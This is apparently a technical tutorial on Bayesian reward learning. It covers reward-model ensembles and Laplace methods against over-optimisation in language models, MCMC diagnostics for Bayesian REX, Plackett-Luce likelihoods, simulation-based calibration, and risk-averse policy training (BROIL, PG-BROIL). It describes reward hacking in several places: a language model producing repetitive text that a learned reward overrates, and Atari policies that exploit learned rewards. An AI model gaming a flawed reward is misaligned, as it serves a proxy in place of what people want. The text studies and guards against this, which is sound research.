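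Later ensembles aimed to prevent over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking in which a response scores highly because the reward model is wrong about it. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns et al., 2024) summarises the early results. Coste et al. found that ensembles reduced the problem, whether they used the mean of their members' scores, the worst score or a penalty for disagreement. Eisenstein et al. found that all members of an ensemble could overrate the same response. Zhang et al. reported that ensembles of low-rank adapters worked about as well as full ensembles, but ensembles of last layers helped little.

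A low-rank adapter keeps a large weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and rank 16, training adjusts 32,000 numbers instead of a million. Yang and colleagues trained one reward model with adapters and then fitted a Laplace approximation to the adapter weights. This gives each response an expected reward r and a variance Λ. They choose responses by r − k√Λ or r − kΛ, where k sets how strongly variance is penalized.

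In their example of what this should prevent, a language model trained too long against a learned reward produced a response that repeated phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The learned reward scored the response 7.1, while a larger reference model scored it −0.9. If a normal response scores 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, then with k = 1 the first formula gives the normal response the higher score whenever the repetitive response has a standard deviation above 2.6.

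The experiment used best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgment and labelled the training pairs for a 70-million-parameter reward model. A language model generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. When a single small reward model selected the responses, their quality, as scored by the large model, eventually fell as n grew. Both penalties improved quality considerably, and the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better when n was small. An ensemble without penalties also beat the single model significantly. Because the large model is also a learned reward, the experiment measures agreement with a better model rather than with people.

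### Posteriors over the last layer

One reason for ensemble members to share most of the network is to save storage. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses ten reward models built on a language model with 2 billion parameters. Storing them separately would take about 90 GB. A version that needs less storage trains one model part of the way and then attaches nine more output layers.

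*RewardUQ* compares four designs on the same data. All use language models from the Qwen 3 family:

| Method | Design | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on one frozen embedding | 32 billion |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 low-rank adapters of rank 16 | 4 billion |
| Dropout | 20 masks before the last layer of a fine-tuned model | 4 billion |
| Laplace on the last layer | One linear reward on a frozen embedding | 32 billion |

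The last design, which *RewardUQ* credits to two 2025 papers, by Das et al. and Cercola et al., closely resembles Bayesian REX. Both freeze an encoding and infer a distribution over linear weights from preferences, but this design fits a Gaussian where Bayesian REX draws samples. The Gaussian is less likely to fail here than on Atari, because the smaller reward models mostly predicted probabilities near 0.5, which correspond to small differences in reward.

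Of the four methods, the Laplace method did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on one of the three training datasets. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods with frozen embeddings did much better when the embedding came from a model that had already learned from 26 million preference pairs. When it came from a general language model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can change the features. This fits the Atari results, where removing the ranking from the encoder's training ruined the policies in most games.

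The comparison ranks methods by how often they are confident and right, with a penalty for being confident and wrong. Suppose two responses have rewards of 2 ± 0.5 and 1 ± 0.7. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 0.73, but the prediction counts as unconfident because the intervals overlap. The extreme values of the rewards give bounds of 0.45 and 0.90 on this probability. These bounds assume that the errors in the two rewards have opposite signs. If the responses are similar, the errors may largely cancel, making the true uncertainty about the preference smaller.

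Preferences don't determine the additive constant in the reward, so the heads of an ensemble can also differ in that constant, which inflates the spread. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a term to the training loss that keeps each head's rewards centred near zero. Brown and colleagues handled the same problem by subtracting player A's return, but the loss term doesn't use any single item as the reference.

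In the detailed calibration tests, on models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average. The error of the bounds was below 0.01, but this is weak evidence that the intervals have the right width, because the error only counts cases where the observed frequency falls outside the bounds. Extremely wide bounds would also have a low error, as would bounds of zero width if the predictions themselves were calibrated. Larger models tended to be more overconfident, which limited the gain from size.

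The widths of the intervals were also partly a choice. They extend two standard deviations either side for dropout and the ensemble of heads, but only half a standard deviation for the Laplace method. To save computation, the Laplace method also omits the factor p(1 − p) from H. This factor is at most 0.25, so omitting it makes each preference count at least four times as much, and the standard deviation is at most half the correct value wherever the data dominate the prior. The resulting intervals may be useful for ranking predictions, but they are not the credible intervals of the stated posterior.

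Calibration is easier to check when the reward has a true value that repeated trials can measure, unlike the reward behind a person's preferences. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) deals with models that score a partial solution by the probability that a given language model will finish it correctly. Running the language model repeatedly from the partial solution gives an estimate of this probability. If six of eight attempts succeed, the estimate is 0.75 with a standard error of about 0.15, and more attempts would reduce the error.

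### Using the uncertainty against over-optimisation

*RewardUQ* tests uncertainty estimates on fixed pairs of responses and deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning. Its results therefore don't establish which method best prevents over-optimisation, in which training pushes the language model towards responses unlike those in the test set.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a penalty like the one in Yang and colleagues' experiment to best-of-n sampling, subtracting a multiple of an uncertainty estimate that should be high for responses unlike the training data. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers a posterior over the reward from a few examples supplied with the prompt, so users can change what the model rewards without retraining it. That paper also describes work by Lou and co-authors, who combined ensembles with predicted noise.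 Their method improved both results on a standard reward-model test and the language models trained with the method.

An uncertainty penalty can correct errors only where the uncertainty estimate is high. If a frozen embedding represents long answers and good answers in the same way, every head and every draw from a last-layer posterior may overrate a long, poor answer by a similar amount. Their spread then stays small, so the penalty barely lowers the answer's score. Adapters can change the embedding, but adapted copies of the same pretrained model may still learn the same mistake, as Eisenstein and co-authors found with ensembles.

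## Checking the sampler and the posterior

A posterior that is too narrow looks the same as one that is justifiably narrow, so the posterior has to be tested. Checks on the sampler should come first, because later results are hard to interpret if the chain has not explored the posterior.

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Mixing | Chains from different starting points disagree, or hold too few independent draws |
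| Double counting | Intervals widen when one ranking counts as one observation |
| Frozen features | Retrained encodings give confident but conflicting answers |
| Coverage | Intervals contain simulated true values too rarely or too often |

### Mixing

Successive samples from a Markov chain resemble each other. The autocorrelation ρₜ is the correlation between a quantity's value at one step and its value t steps later. The effective sample size converts N dependent draws into the number of independent draws that would estimate the average equally well:

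N / (1 + 2 × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

If ρ₁ is 0.9 and the correlation shrinks by the same factor at every further step, the autocorrelations sum to 9 and the denominator is 19, so 1,900 draws give an effective sample size of 100.

A single chain can look stable because it is stuck, so the usual test compares several. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend at least four chains with different starting points. Their statistic R̂ splits each chain in half. If W is the average variance within the halves and V is the variance of the halves' averages, then for long chains

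R̂ ≈ √(1 + V/W)

When all the chains cover the same distribution, the variance between their means, V, is small relative to the variance within chains, W, and R̂ is close to 1. The traditional limit of 1.1 allows V to reach about 21% of W. Vehtari and colleagues found that R̂ can fall below 1.1 well before convergence, so they recommend a limit of 1.01, which allows V to reach about 2% of W.

The traditional R̂ can also miss poor sampling of the tails, which matters for cautious decisions. In one experiment, three chains were correct and the fourth had only a third of the right variance, so it hardly visited the tails. R̂ stayed well under 1.1 because the chains' averages agreed. Vehtari and colleagues therefore replace the values with their ranks, compute R̂ once on these and once on the distances from the median, and report the larger result. They also recommend an effective sample size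 above 400, and reporting a separate one for the 5th and 95th percentiles.

Mixing checks for Bayesian REX should track the return of each policy under evaluation, because the 64 weights have no individual meaning and a policy's return can mix slowly even if most weights appear to mix well.

### How many independent draws Bayesian REX has

Brown and colleagues list the settings of their chain but don't report autocorrelation, effective sample size or a comparison of chains alongside them. The settings are enough for a rough calculation in an idealised case where the posterior is flat and the chain accepts every proposal.

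With a step of 0.005 in 64 dimensions, the component of the random change perpendicular to the weight vector has a squared length of about 63 × 0.005² = 0.001575. After rescaling, the cosine of the angle between the old and new vectors averages about 1 − 0.001575/2 = 0.99921. On a flat posterior, this is also the autocorrelation of any policy's return from one step to the next, so the correlation takes about 1,270 steps to fall by a factor of e. The effective sample size is the number of steps divided by about 2,540, so 200,000 steps are equivalent to about 80 independent draws, of which around four lie below the 5th percentile. Thinning the chain to 9,750 samples saves storage but adds no information.

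Eighty draws are enough to estimate an average roughly, but rather few for estimating a tail. To find the error of a percentile, Vehtari and colleagues use the effective sample size of a yes-or-no variable, here whether the return is below the threshold. This variable flips quickly when the return is near the threshold, so its effective sample size is higher, about 175 in the idealised case. Their method then gives a 90% interval from the 3rd to the 9th percentile, so the value reported as the 0.05-VaR could be anything from the 0.03-VaR to the 0.09-VaR.

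Sampling error affects some conclusions more than others. In Beam Rider, the policy that never acts had a mean predicted return of 102.5 and a 0.05-VaR of −1,557. If its returns across the posterior are roughly Gaussian, their standard deviation is about 1,000, and 80 draws leave a standard error of about 110 on the mean. With an error that large, the chain can't establish that the mean is positive, let alone that it exceeds the 57.6 of the best player tested, so the high average may be due to sampling error. The 0.05-VaR would be between about −1,800 and −1,280, still far below the 7.9 of the weakest player, so the conclusion that doing nothing is risky holds even with this error.

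A real chain rejects some proposals, and if it rejects half of them regardless of position, the 80 draws become 40. A real posterior is also more concentrated than a flat one, which speeds up the chain because the number of steps needed to cross a region is proportional to the square of its width. If a ranking halves the range of some combination of weights, the chain needs a quarter as many steps to cross that range. However, 12 recordings constrain at most 12 of the 64 dimensions. In the other 52, the posterior stays nearly flat and rejections still slow the chain, so 80 is probably optimistic for policies that behave unlike the demonstrations.

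Separate peaks in the posterior are less of a concern here. Each preference restricts the weight vectors to one hemisphere of the sphere they lie on, so the weights that satisfy a complete ranking form one connected region.

The remedy takes little computing time. At 3 milliseconds per proposal, 400 effective draws would take about a million steps, or 50 minutes on the laptop that Brown and colleagues used. Four chains of the original length would fall slightly short, with 320 effective draws and an R̂ of about 1.012. Increasing the step size helps more, as long as the chain still accepts a fair share of proposals. The step size of 0.05 used for Seaquest reduces the 1,270 steps to 14 in the idealised case, so a chain of 200,000 steps would yield about 7,000 independent draws.

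### Sixty-six pairs from one ranking

A chain that mixes well can still sample from the wrong posterior. Bayesian REX treats its 66 pairs as separate judgments, even if the person sorted the 12 recordings only once. The Plackett-Luce model treats the ranking as one observation. It assumes that the person picks the best recording, then the best of those left, and so on:

P(ranking | R) = ∏ᵢ exp(β × R(τᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(β × R(τⱼ))

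The product runs down the ranking from the best recording, and the sum covers the recordings not yet chosen, including τᵢ. Twelve recordings give 11 factors, because the last choice has only one option. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) notes that the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry for two items. Within a longer ranking, each pair taken alone also follows Bradley-Terry, according to *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017). The two likelihoods therefore give the same probability for any one pair and differ only in how much evidence all the pairs together provide.

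Three recordings on the robot's floor are enough to see the difference. All start at C3. The first takes the western route to the dock. The second goes north over the carpet. The third also goes north, but bumps into the wall on the way and spends an extra step on the carpet. The person ranks them in that order. Under the carpet-averse reward the returns are 10, 0 and −10, and under the dock-only reward they are all 10. With β = 0.2, the calculation is as follows:

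| Likelihood | Carpet-averse | Dock-only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of three pairs | 0.881 × 0.881 × 0.982 = 0.762 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 6.1 |
| Plackett-Luce | 0.867 × 0.881 = 0.763 | 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.167 | 4.6 |

Multiplying the pairwise probabilities overstates the ranking's evidence against the dock-only reward. Three separate comparisons can form a cycle, in which the first recording beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. A person who sorts the recordings can't produce a cycle, but the product assigns cycles a probability of 25% under the dock-only reward and only 3% under the carpet-averse one. Dividing each likelihood by the probability of no cycle lowers the ratio from 6.1 to 4.7, so cycles account for nearly all of the overstatement.

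The gap grows with the number of recordings. With 12 recordings and a reward of zero everywhere, the product over the 66 pairs is about 10⁻²⁰, whereas a person who sorts the recordings at random produces any given ranking with probability 1/12!, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

The product of pairs makes the posterior too narrow, by an amount that can be calculated when the returns of all m recordings are nearly equal. The curvature of the log-likelihood, which determines the width, is then proportional to m(m − 1)/4 for the product of pairs and to m − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) for Plackett-Luce. These expressions equal 1.5 and 1.17 with three recordings, and 33 and 8.9 with 12. With 12 recordings, the product of pairs therefore gives a standard deviation about half as large as Plackett-Luce does, where the evidence outweighs the prior.

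On Atari the effect is probably smaller, because the predicted returns are often so far apart that both likelihoods act as hard constraints. Testing this takes one more run of the chain, changing only the formula that combines the 12 returns the program already computes for every proposal. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) uses Plackett-Luce with the same kind of reward, a weighted sum of fixed features. It also allows for several people with different rewards, which a single weight vector can't represent.

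A simpler correction is to use only pairs that share no recording. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) splits rankings into such pairs because they are independent under Plackett-Luce. Twelve recordings give six pairs, which keep about a third of the information in the near-equal case.

Bayesian REX also accepts incomplete rankings, with which the problem can be worse than a narrow posterior. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) describes an earlier proof that giving equal weight to every pair implied by a partial ordering can produce an error that persists even with unlimited data.

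Plackett-Luce assumes that the person ranks recordings by repeatedly picking the best one left. Rankings made by repeatedly removing the worst one follow a different formula. Like Bradley-Terry, Plackett-Luce gives the same probabilities if the same amount is added to every return, as *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett--Luce model* (2023) notes.

### The frozen encoding

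Bayesian REX draws its weights from P(w | D, φ), where φ is the one encoding that training happened to produce. A full posterior would average over encodings as well. For the question of whether policy X is better than policy Y, that means

P(X better | D) = Σₖ P(φₖ | D) × P(X better | D, φₖ)

Suppose five encodings, trained from different random starts and given equal weight, put the probability that X is better at 0.97, 0.95, 0.40, 0.99 and 0.15. The average is 0.69. Someone who trained only the first encoding would report 0.97, and no diagnostic of the chain would show that other encodings disagree, because the chain samples correctly from the posterior for that encoding.

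The comparison should use such probabilities, or the ranking of the policies, rather than raw returns. Each encoding has its own features and fixes the length of its own weight vector, so returns under different encodings are not on the same scale.

Using the same ranking to learn the features and then the weights can also make the posterior too narrow. A fair test is to leave one recording out of both stages, retrain the encoding, sample the weights and predict how the omitted recording compares with the other 11. Repeating this for each recording takes 12 training runs. If the predictions are 99% confident on average but right only 85% of the time, the posterior is too narrow. This is a rough estimate because each pair is tested twice and the pairs share recordings.

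Neither check detects a feature missing from every encoding, since all the encodings are learned from the same recordings. Other fields that fit one model to the output of another also have to carry uncertainty from the first stage to the second. *Validating uncertainty propagation approaches for two-stage Bayesian spatial models using simulation-based calibration* (2025) examines ways of doing this for spatial data, using simulation-based calibration, which is described next.

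### Simulation-based calibration

Simulated people have known rewards, so it's possible to count how often a posterior contains the truth. One success proves little, because a posterior that is much too wide also contains the truth, and a correct 90% interval should miss it one time in ten. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, repeat the exercise over many truths:

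1. Draw a reward from the prior.
2. Simulate the evidence that a person with this reward would give.
3. Run the sampler on that evidence and thin the chain to L nearly independent draws.
4. Choose a quantity, such as a policy's return, and count how many draws put it below its true value. This count is the rank, from 0 to L.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the computation is right, the true reward is one more draw from the posterior, so every rank is equally likely and the histogram is flat. A ∪ shape means the posterior is too narrow on average, since the true reward too often ranks above or below nearly all the draws. A ∩ shape means it is too wide, and a slope means it is biased. Autocorrelated draws produce spikes at both ends, which is another reason to check mixing first. Counting how often a 90% interval contains the true reward is a coarser version of the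 same test.

The method also finds mistakes in code. Talts and colleagues simulated a regression coefficient from a prior with a standard deviation of 10 but fitted the model using a prior with a standard deviation of 1, which produced the ∪ shape. On the original version of that regression, a general-purpose variational method was strongly biased, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo passed the check.

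Like interval coverage, the histogram doesn't detect a program that ignores the evidence and returns the prior. Ranking a quantity that involves the evidence, such as the likelihood of the simulated ranking, can expose this error. The simulated ranking is usually more likely under the true reward than under random draws from the prior, so for such a program the ranks would cluster at the high end.

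The first step needs a small change for Bayesian REX, whose prior requires the lowest-ranked recording to have a non-negative return. That recording is unknown until the ranking exists, so all 12 returns should be required to be non-negative instead. This has the same effect whenever the weights satisfy the ranking. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 repetitions per bar of the histogram. With 20 bars and 99 independent draws per repetition, the test needs 400 chains of about 250,000 steps at the default width, which would take 84 hours on one laptop processor. The chains are independent, so eight processors would finish overnight. The test is impractical for Boltzmann demonstrations on Atari, where one proposal can take hours.

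The simulated person can follow a different model from the one the sampler assumes. *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy* (2024) uses the same histograms to compare how well different models perform on data that don't match them. Here, the simulation could draw rankings from Plackett-Luce while the sampler multiplies the likelihoods of all 66 pairs. When the returns are nearly equal and the prior has little influence, the 90% intervals would contain the truth less than 60% of the time. A simulation could also take the true reward from a larger network and retrain the encoding on every simulated ranking. This would test the frozen features as well, but would require 400 training runs.

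### Coverage for rewards that nobody knows

The test of QVIRL on 100 random grids comes close to simulation-based calibration, because the true rewards were drawn from the prior that the methods used. QVIRL's intervals passed, and AVRIL's were far too narrow. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) report that 90% intervals from the reference sampler, ValueWalk, covered 88.8% of the true rewards, with a standard error of 0.4 points. The shortfall is three standard errors, so it is probably real, though small. It would arise if ValueWalk's 5,000 samples were so correlated that they amounted to only about a hundred effective draws for estimating the percentiles.

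Atari games have a known reward, the score, but each game supplies only one. Five games therefore give five trials per policy, and intervals with true 80% coverage would contain the correct value in all five about a third of the time. The score is also on a different scale from the learned reward and may not be a weighted sum of the learned features, so the only direct comparison is whether the two rank policies in the same order.

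A real person's true reward weights are unknown, but coverage can be checked on simulated people instead. Most weight vectors drawn at random from 64 dimensions describe rewards that nobody holds, so coverage can be good on average and still poor for the few that resemble what people want. Simulation also won't reveal a misspecified model of the person if the simulated people follow the same model. Real people can answer further comparisons, and these can be used to test the posterior's predictions. Zhou and Biyik's test of PreferenceEKF checked whether predicted probabilities matched the frequency of the answers, and the same can be done with human answers for any posterior. This tests the reward only on the kinds of behaviour that appear in the comparisons. A policy trained on the learned reward can behave in other ways, so the comparisons need to include recordings of that policy.

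## Performance bounds, cautious policies and new queries

An engineer can use a posterior that has passed its checks to compute a lower bound on a trained policy's return, train a more cautious policy, or decide what to ask the person next.

### A bound without observed rewards

Methods for evaluating a new policy before anyone relies on it usually start from recordings that include the rewards. Brown and colleagues define the same problem for the case where nobody observed any rewards. The inputs are the environment without its reward function, a set of demonstrations, a policy π and an error probability δ. The task is to compute a number b from these inputs such that

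P(V(π, R*) ≥ b) ≥ 1 − δ

Here R* is the person's true reward and V(π, R*) is the policy's expected return under it. With δ = 0.05, the bound should hold with 95% probability. Brown and colleagues call this high-confidence policy evaluation.

Posterior samples give such a bound directly, as the 0.05-VaR of the policy's return when δ = 0.05. Brown and Niekum (2018) also used posterior samples to bound the policy loss, but their method required solving control problems. Bayesian REX avoids this because its rewards are weighted sums of fixed features. If the rows of a matrix W hold the sampled weight vectors and Φ holds the policy's expected feature counts, WΦ lists the policy's return under every sample.

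Suppose the sampler has returned five weight vectors of length 1 for the robot's floor. The three policies are the northern and western routes from C3 and one that spends 20 steps on the carpet and never docks. Returns are undiscounted.

| Weights (dock, carpet) | Northern, counts (1, 1) | Western, counts (1, 0) | Carpet only, counts (0, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.60) | 1.40 | 0.80 | 12.0 |
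| (0.60, 0.80) | 1.40 | 0.60 | 16.0 |
| (0.96, 0.28) | 1.24 | 0.96 | 5.6 |
| (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| (0.80, −0.60) | 0.20 | 0.80 | −12.0 |
| **Mean** | 1.05 | 0.83 | 4.3 |
| **0.2-VaR** | 0.20 | 0.60 | −12.0 |

Staying on the carpet has the highest mean return and by far the lowest VaR. Each step there adds the same unknown weight, so the spread of the returns grows in proportion to the number of steps. On Atari, multiplying 9,750 sampled weight vectors by a vector of 64 features takes 624,000 multiplications.

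### The bounds on Atari

Brown and colleagues computed bounds for four partly trained policies, labelled A to D in order of strength, and for a policy that never acts. The bounds are in units of the learned reward, so they are useful only for ranking policies within the same game.

| Game | Mean: D | Mean: nothing | 0.05-VaR: A | 0.05-VaR: D | 0.05-VaR: nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 57.6 | 102.5 | 7.9 | 31.5 | −1,557.1 |
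| Breakout | 13.9 | 41.2 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| Enduro | 526.2 | 245.9 | 48.2 | 192.9 | −31.7 |
| Seaquest | 55.8 | 2,471.6 | 10.8 | 25.3 | 842.5 |
| Space Invaders | 150.5 | 18.8 | 20.6 | 63.8 | 3.8 |

The bound helps most clearly in Beam Rider, where doing nothing has the highest mean but a bound far below that of the weakest player. Brown and colleagues suggest that checking the bound as well as the mean may be one way to detect reward hacking. In Enduro and Space Invaders, doing nothing already had the lowest mean, so the bound wasn't needed to rule it out.

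In Breakout, ranking the policies by the bound moved the do-nothing policy from first place to fourth out of five, still ahead of player A. That ranking depends on the length of the run. The do-nothing policy never releases the ball, so the screen presumably hardly changes and the return under each sampled reward grows steadily with time. Its bound of 1.0 comes from a run of 7,000 steps. Over 99,994 steps, the length of the run in the comparison with ensembles, its bound would be about 14, higher than the bounds of all four players.

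The bound failed in Seaquest. The mean predicted reward per step was between 0.022 and 0.025 for all five policies, including the one that did nothing, so the learned reward was mostly a reward for surviving. Nearly every posterior sample shared this error, and a low percentile can reveal an error only if the samples disagree about it. Brown and colleagues then added one ranked recording of 3,000 do-nothing steps and reran the chain, which lowered the bound for doing nothing from 842.5 to −578.2. The new posterior ranked the other four policies slightly less accurately, placing D, the best of them, below B and C.

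A good policy can have a low bound if it does something the demonstrations never showed. The Breakout policy trained on the MAP reward scored 401 points, almost ten times D's score, but had the lowest bound of all, −370.2. The best demonstration had scored 32, so none of them reached the top layers of bricks, and the ranking left open whether hitting those was desirable. Brown and colleagues added a recording of this policy, ranked above the 12 demonstrations, and one of doing nothing, ranked below them. The policy's bound rose to 289.1, and the bound for doing nothing became −13.5. A low bound is therefore a reason for a person to inspect the policy, since the bound alone can't be used to tell whether unfamiliar behaviour is harmful.

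Ranking by bound also matched ranking by score for some trained policies. In Enduro, the policy trained on the mean reward had a bound of 547.5 and scored 497, while the one trained on the MAP reward had a bound of 113.3 and scored 134. The appendix text swaps the two names, but its table agrees with the main results. In Space Invaders, the bounds were 171.7 and 145.0, and the scores were 1,144 and 928.

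A test on 2,000-step recordings from Beam Rider was less reassuring:

| Policy | 0.05-VaR | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the game score | 19.5 | 2,135 |
| Trained on the Bayesian REX MAP reward | 38.1 | 649 |
| Moves back and forth between firing lanes | 10.2 | 2 |

The third policy exploits the reward that an earlier version of the method had learned, and it had the lowest bound under the new posterior. But the policy trained on the new posterior's own MAP reward had a bound twice as high as another policy's, even though the other policy scored three times as much. Optimisation tends to find behaviour that the learned reward overrates. This wouldn't matter if the posterior were correct, because a 95% bound would be just as reliable for a policy chosen using that posterior. This reversed ranking therefore suggests an error in the features or the likelihood, although a single case can't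 establish it.

### Human players and the length of the game

One member of the team also recorded themselves playing in deliberately different ways. In Beam Rider, they played well, played badly, pretended to play without hitting enemies, and flew into enemy fire. The bounds for these recordings were 5.8, 4.5, 2.4 and 0.8 respectively, which ranked them in the same order as their scores. In Enduro, the bounds correctly ranked a good drive first, ahead of one that alternately passed cars and let them pass, and ranked a drive that rammed other cars last. Within each game, the recordings were equally long.

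In Space Invaders they were not, and the bounds mostly followed the length:

| Recording | Steps | Score | 0.05-VaR, whole recording | 0.05-VaR, first 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays well | 1,225 | 515 | 89.2 | 22.8 |
| Hides and never shoots | 938 | 0 | 39.0 | 13.8 |
| Shoots to miss | 867 | 0 | 29.9 | 11.3 |
| Shoots only two columns of aliens | 728 | 315 | 25.9 | 15.0 |
| Flees and never shoots | 722 | 0 | 19.8 | 11.9 |
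| Shoots its own shelters | 712 | 80 | 20.6 | 13.3 |
| Fires without moving | 638 | 210 | 18.6 | 17.1 |
| Seeks out enemy fire | 266 | 0 | −13.2 | – |

Over whole recordings, hiding had a higher bound than shooting two columns of aliens. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps, the three recordings with the highest scores ranked highest. So the reward does contain information about shooting aliens, but the reward from staying alive outweighs it if the game is long enough. Cutting recordings to equal length helps to diagnose the problem but doesn't change the reward, so a policy trained on that reward can still gain by staying alive.

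### What "confidence" covers

The 95% is a posterior probability over rewards, so it depends on everything used to compute the posterior. If the encoding lacks a carpet feature, the northern and western routes get the same bound. If the person's rankings contain mistakes, or if β is too high, the sampled rewards can all be wrong in the same way. If the chain has mixed poorly, the estimated 5th percentile may be the 3rd or the 9th. The bound also uses feature counts from a particular environment, so moving the robot to another floor requires new counts.

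Even with a correct posterior, the bound covers only the average return over many games, so a policy can satisfy it and still play some games terribly. Each bound also applies to only one policy, so among 20 policies with 95% bounds, one bound fails on average.

### Training for the mean and the tail

A bound rates a policy that already exists. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use the posterior to train the policy. Their method, BROIL, maximises

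λ × (mean return) + (1 − λ) × CVaR

over the sampled rewards. With λ = 1, this gives the optimal policy for the mean reward, and with λ = 0 only the tail counts. They chose CVaR partly because maximising VaR directly is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

In the earlier example with ten sampled rewards, the northern route from C3 had a mean of 7.02 and a CVaR of 0.9 over the worst fifth, while the western route earned 6.56 under every reward. The northern route scores higher only if 7.02λ + 0.9(1 − λ) exceeds 6.56, so λ must be above 0.92. A robot that gives the CVaR a weight of just 0.1 therefore takes the western route, around the carpet.

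To optimise CVaR at level δ, BROIL uses an equivalent definition:

CVaR = the maximum over σ of [σ − (1/δ) × average of max(0, σ − return)]

For the northern route, the best σ is 2.7. Only the return of −0.9 falls short of it, by 3.6, so the average shortfall over ten rewards is 0.36 and the formula gives 2.7 − 5 × 0.36 = 0.9, as before. BROIL searches over σ and the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. Returns are linear in these visit counts. So are the environment's constraints, which require the visits to each state to equal its starting probability plus γ times the visits that flow into it. The problem is therefore a linear programme, which standard software can solve. A grid of 3,600 states took two minutes on a laptop once the posterior samples had been drawn.

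Brown, Niekum and Petrik illustrate the effect of λ with a factory machine that passes through four stages of wear. At each stage, the owner can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing costs little on average, but the cost has a long tail that grows as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 rewards from the prior and set CVaR to cover the worst 1%. With λ = 1, the policy never replaces parts, whereas with λ = 0 it always replaces them in the last stage and sometimes in the second and third. Randomising can help because both actions have uncertain costs, and a mixture avoids relying fully on either.

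### Caution in continuous control

BROIL needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, remove both requirements. Their method, PG-BROIL, repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy and record some trajectories.
2. Compute the policy's average return under each sampled reward.
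3. Find the best σ by trying each of these returns.
4. Multiply the probability of each reward by λ + (1 − λ)/δ if its return is at or below σ, and by λ otherwise.
5. Adjust the policy to make actions that do well under the weighted rewards more likely.

With ten equally likely rewards, δ = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, each of the two worst rewards gets a weight of 0.30 and each of the other eight gets 0.05. The method scores every trajectory under all the rewards, but it needs no more trajectories than ordinary training.

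Javed and colleagues tested the method on two robot tasks, with posteriors from Bayesian REX. In the first, a robot collects rubbish in a white area and should avoid the grey edges. It learns from three comparisons. In the second, an arm moves to a target. None of the five comparisons shows the arm entering a certain region, which later sometimes lies between the arm and its target.

| Policy | Rubbish collected | Steps in grey area | Steps in unknown region | Steps at target |
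|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimises the maximum-likelihood reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Optimises the mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The arm experiment tests caution more directly. The weight on the unknown region ranged from −1 to 1 across the posterior, but both point estimates happened to be positive, so the robots that relied on them often entered the region. PG-BROIL mostly stayed out. It also spent slightly more steps at the target, but this difference means little given standard deviations of 60 to 70 steps and only three training runs.

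The result for rubbish needs a different explanation. The mean reward gave roughly equal weight to being in the white area and to picking up rubbish, so a robot could earn most of the reward by staying in the white area. Many sampled rewards gave the white area a negative weight, and under those the robot could gain only by collecting rubbish. But new rubbish always appears in the white area, so the best policy for the mean reward should also collect plenty of it. The low figure of 1.6 probably means that reinforcement learning stopped at a mediocre policy, and some of PG-BROIL's advantage may come from a clearer training signal.

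In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL averaged 23.9 points, while none of five alternatives averaged more than 1.7. Javed and colleagues report the λ that worked best among those they tried, 0.3 for Boxing and 0.8 for the rubbish task. Choosing λ this way requires knowing the true reward. All three tasks used two or three hand-made features, so these results don't show whether PG-BROIL would bring the same gains with features learned from pixels.

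### Too much caution

With λ = 0, the two worst rewards in the ten-reward example would each get a weight of 0.5 and the rest would get none. As the policy improves under those two, others take their place, and training can swing back and forth. In a navigation task, Javed and colleagues found that λ = 0, the most cautious setting, gave a policy with both a lower mean and a lower CVaR than λ = 0.2. They suspect that the abrupt switch in the weights is the cause, but a smoother risk measure gave similar results.

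A policy can also be too cautious even when the optimisation works perfectly. Brown, Niekum and Petrik mention a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. For learned rewards, the problem gets worse with every feature that the evidence leaves undetermined, because any unfamiliar behaviour then scores terribly under some sampled reward. The Breakout policy that scored 401 had a bound of −370, so optimising a strongly cautious objective would probably have led to play closer to the demonstrations instead.

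BROIL can measure tail risk using either the return itself or the return minus the demonstrator's return. In one grid, a demonstrator kept to white squares on the way to the exit and never entered the red ones. Some sampled rewards penalized white squares as well. With λ = 0, the policy based on the return took a shortcut to the exit through a red square. The policy based on the difference avoided red altogether, because penalties on white squares also lowered the demonstrator's return. Using the difference suits a demonstrator whose route is known to be acceptable, while using the return itself can improve on a poor one. Either policy may differ from what a person would call careful, and Brown, Niekum and Petrik say that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety.

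### Choosing the next comparison

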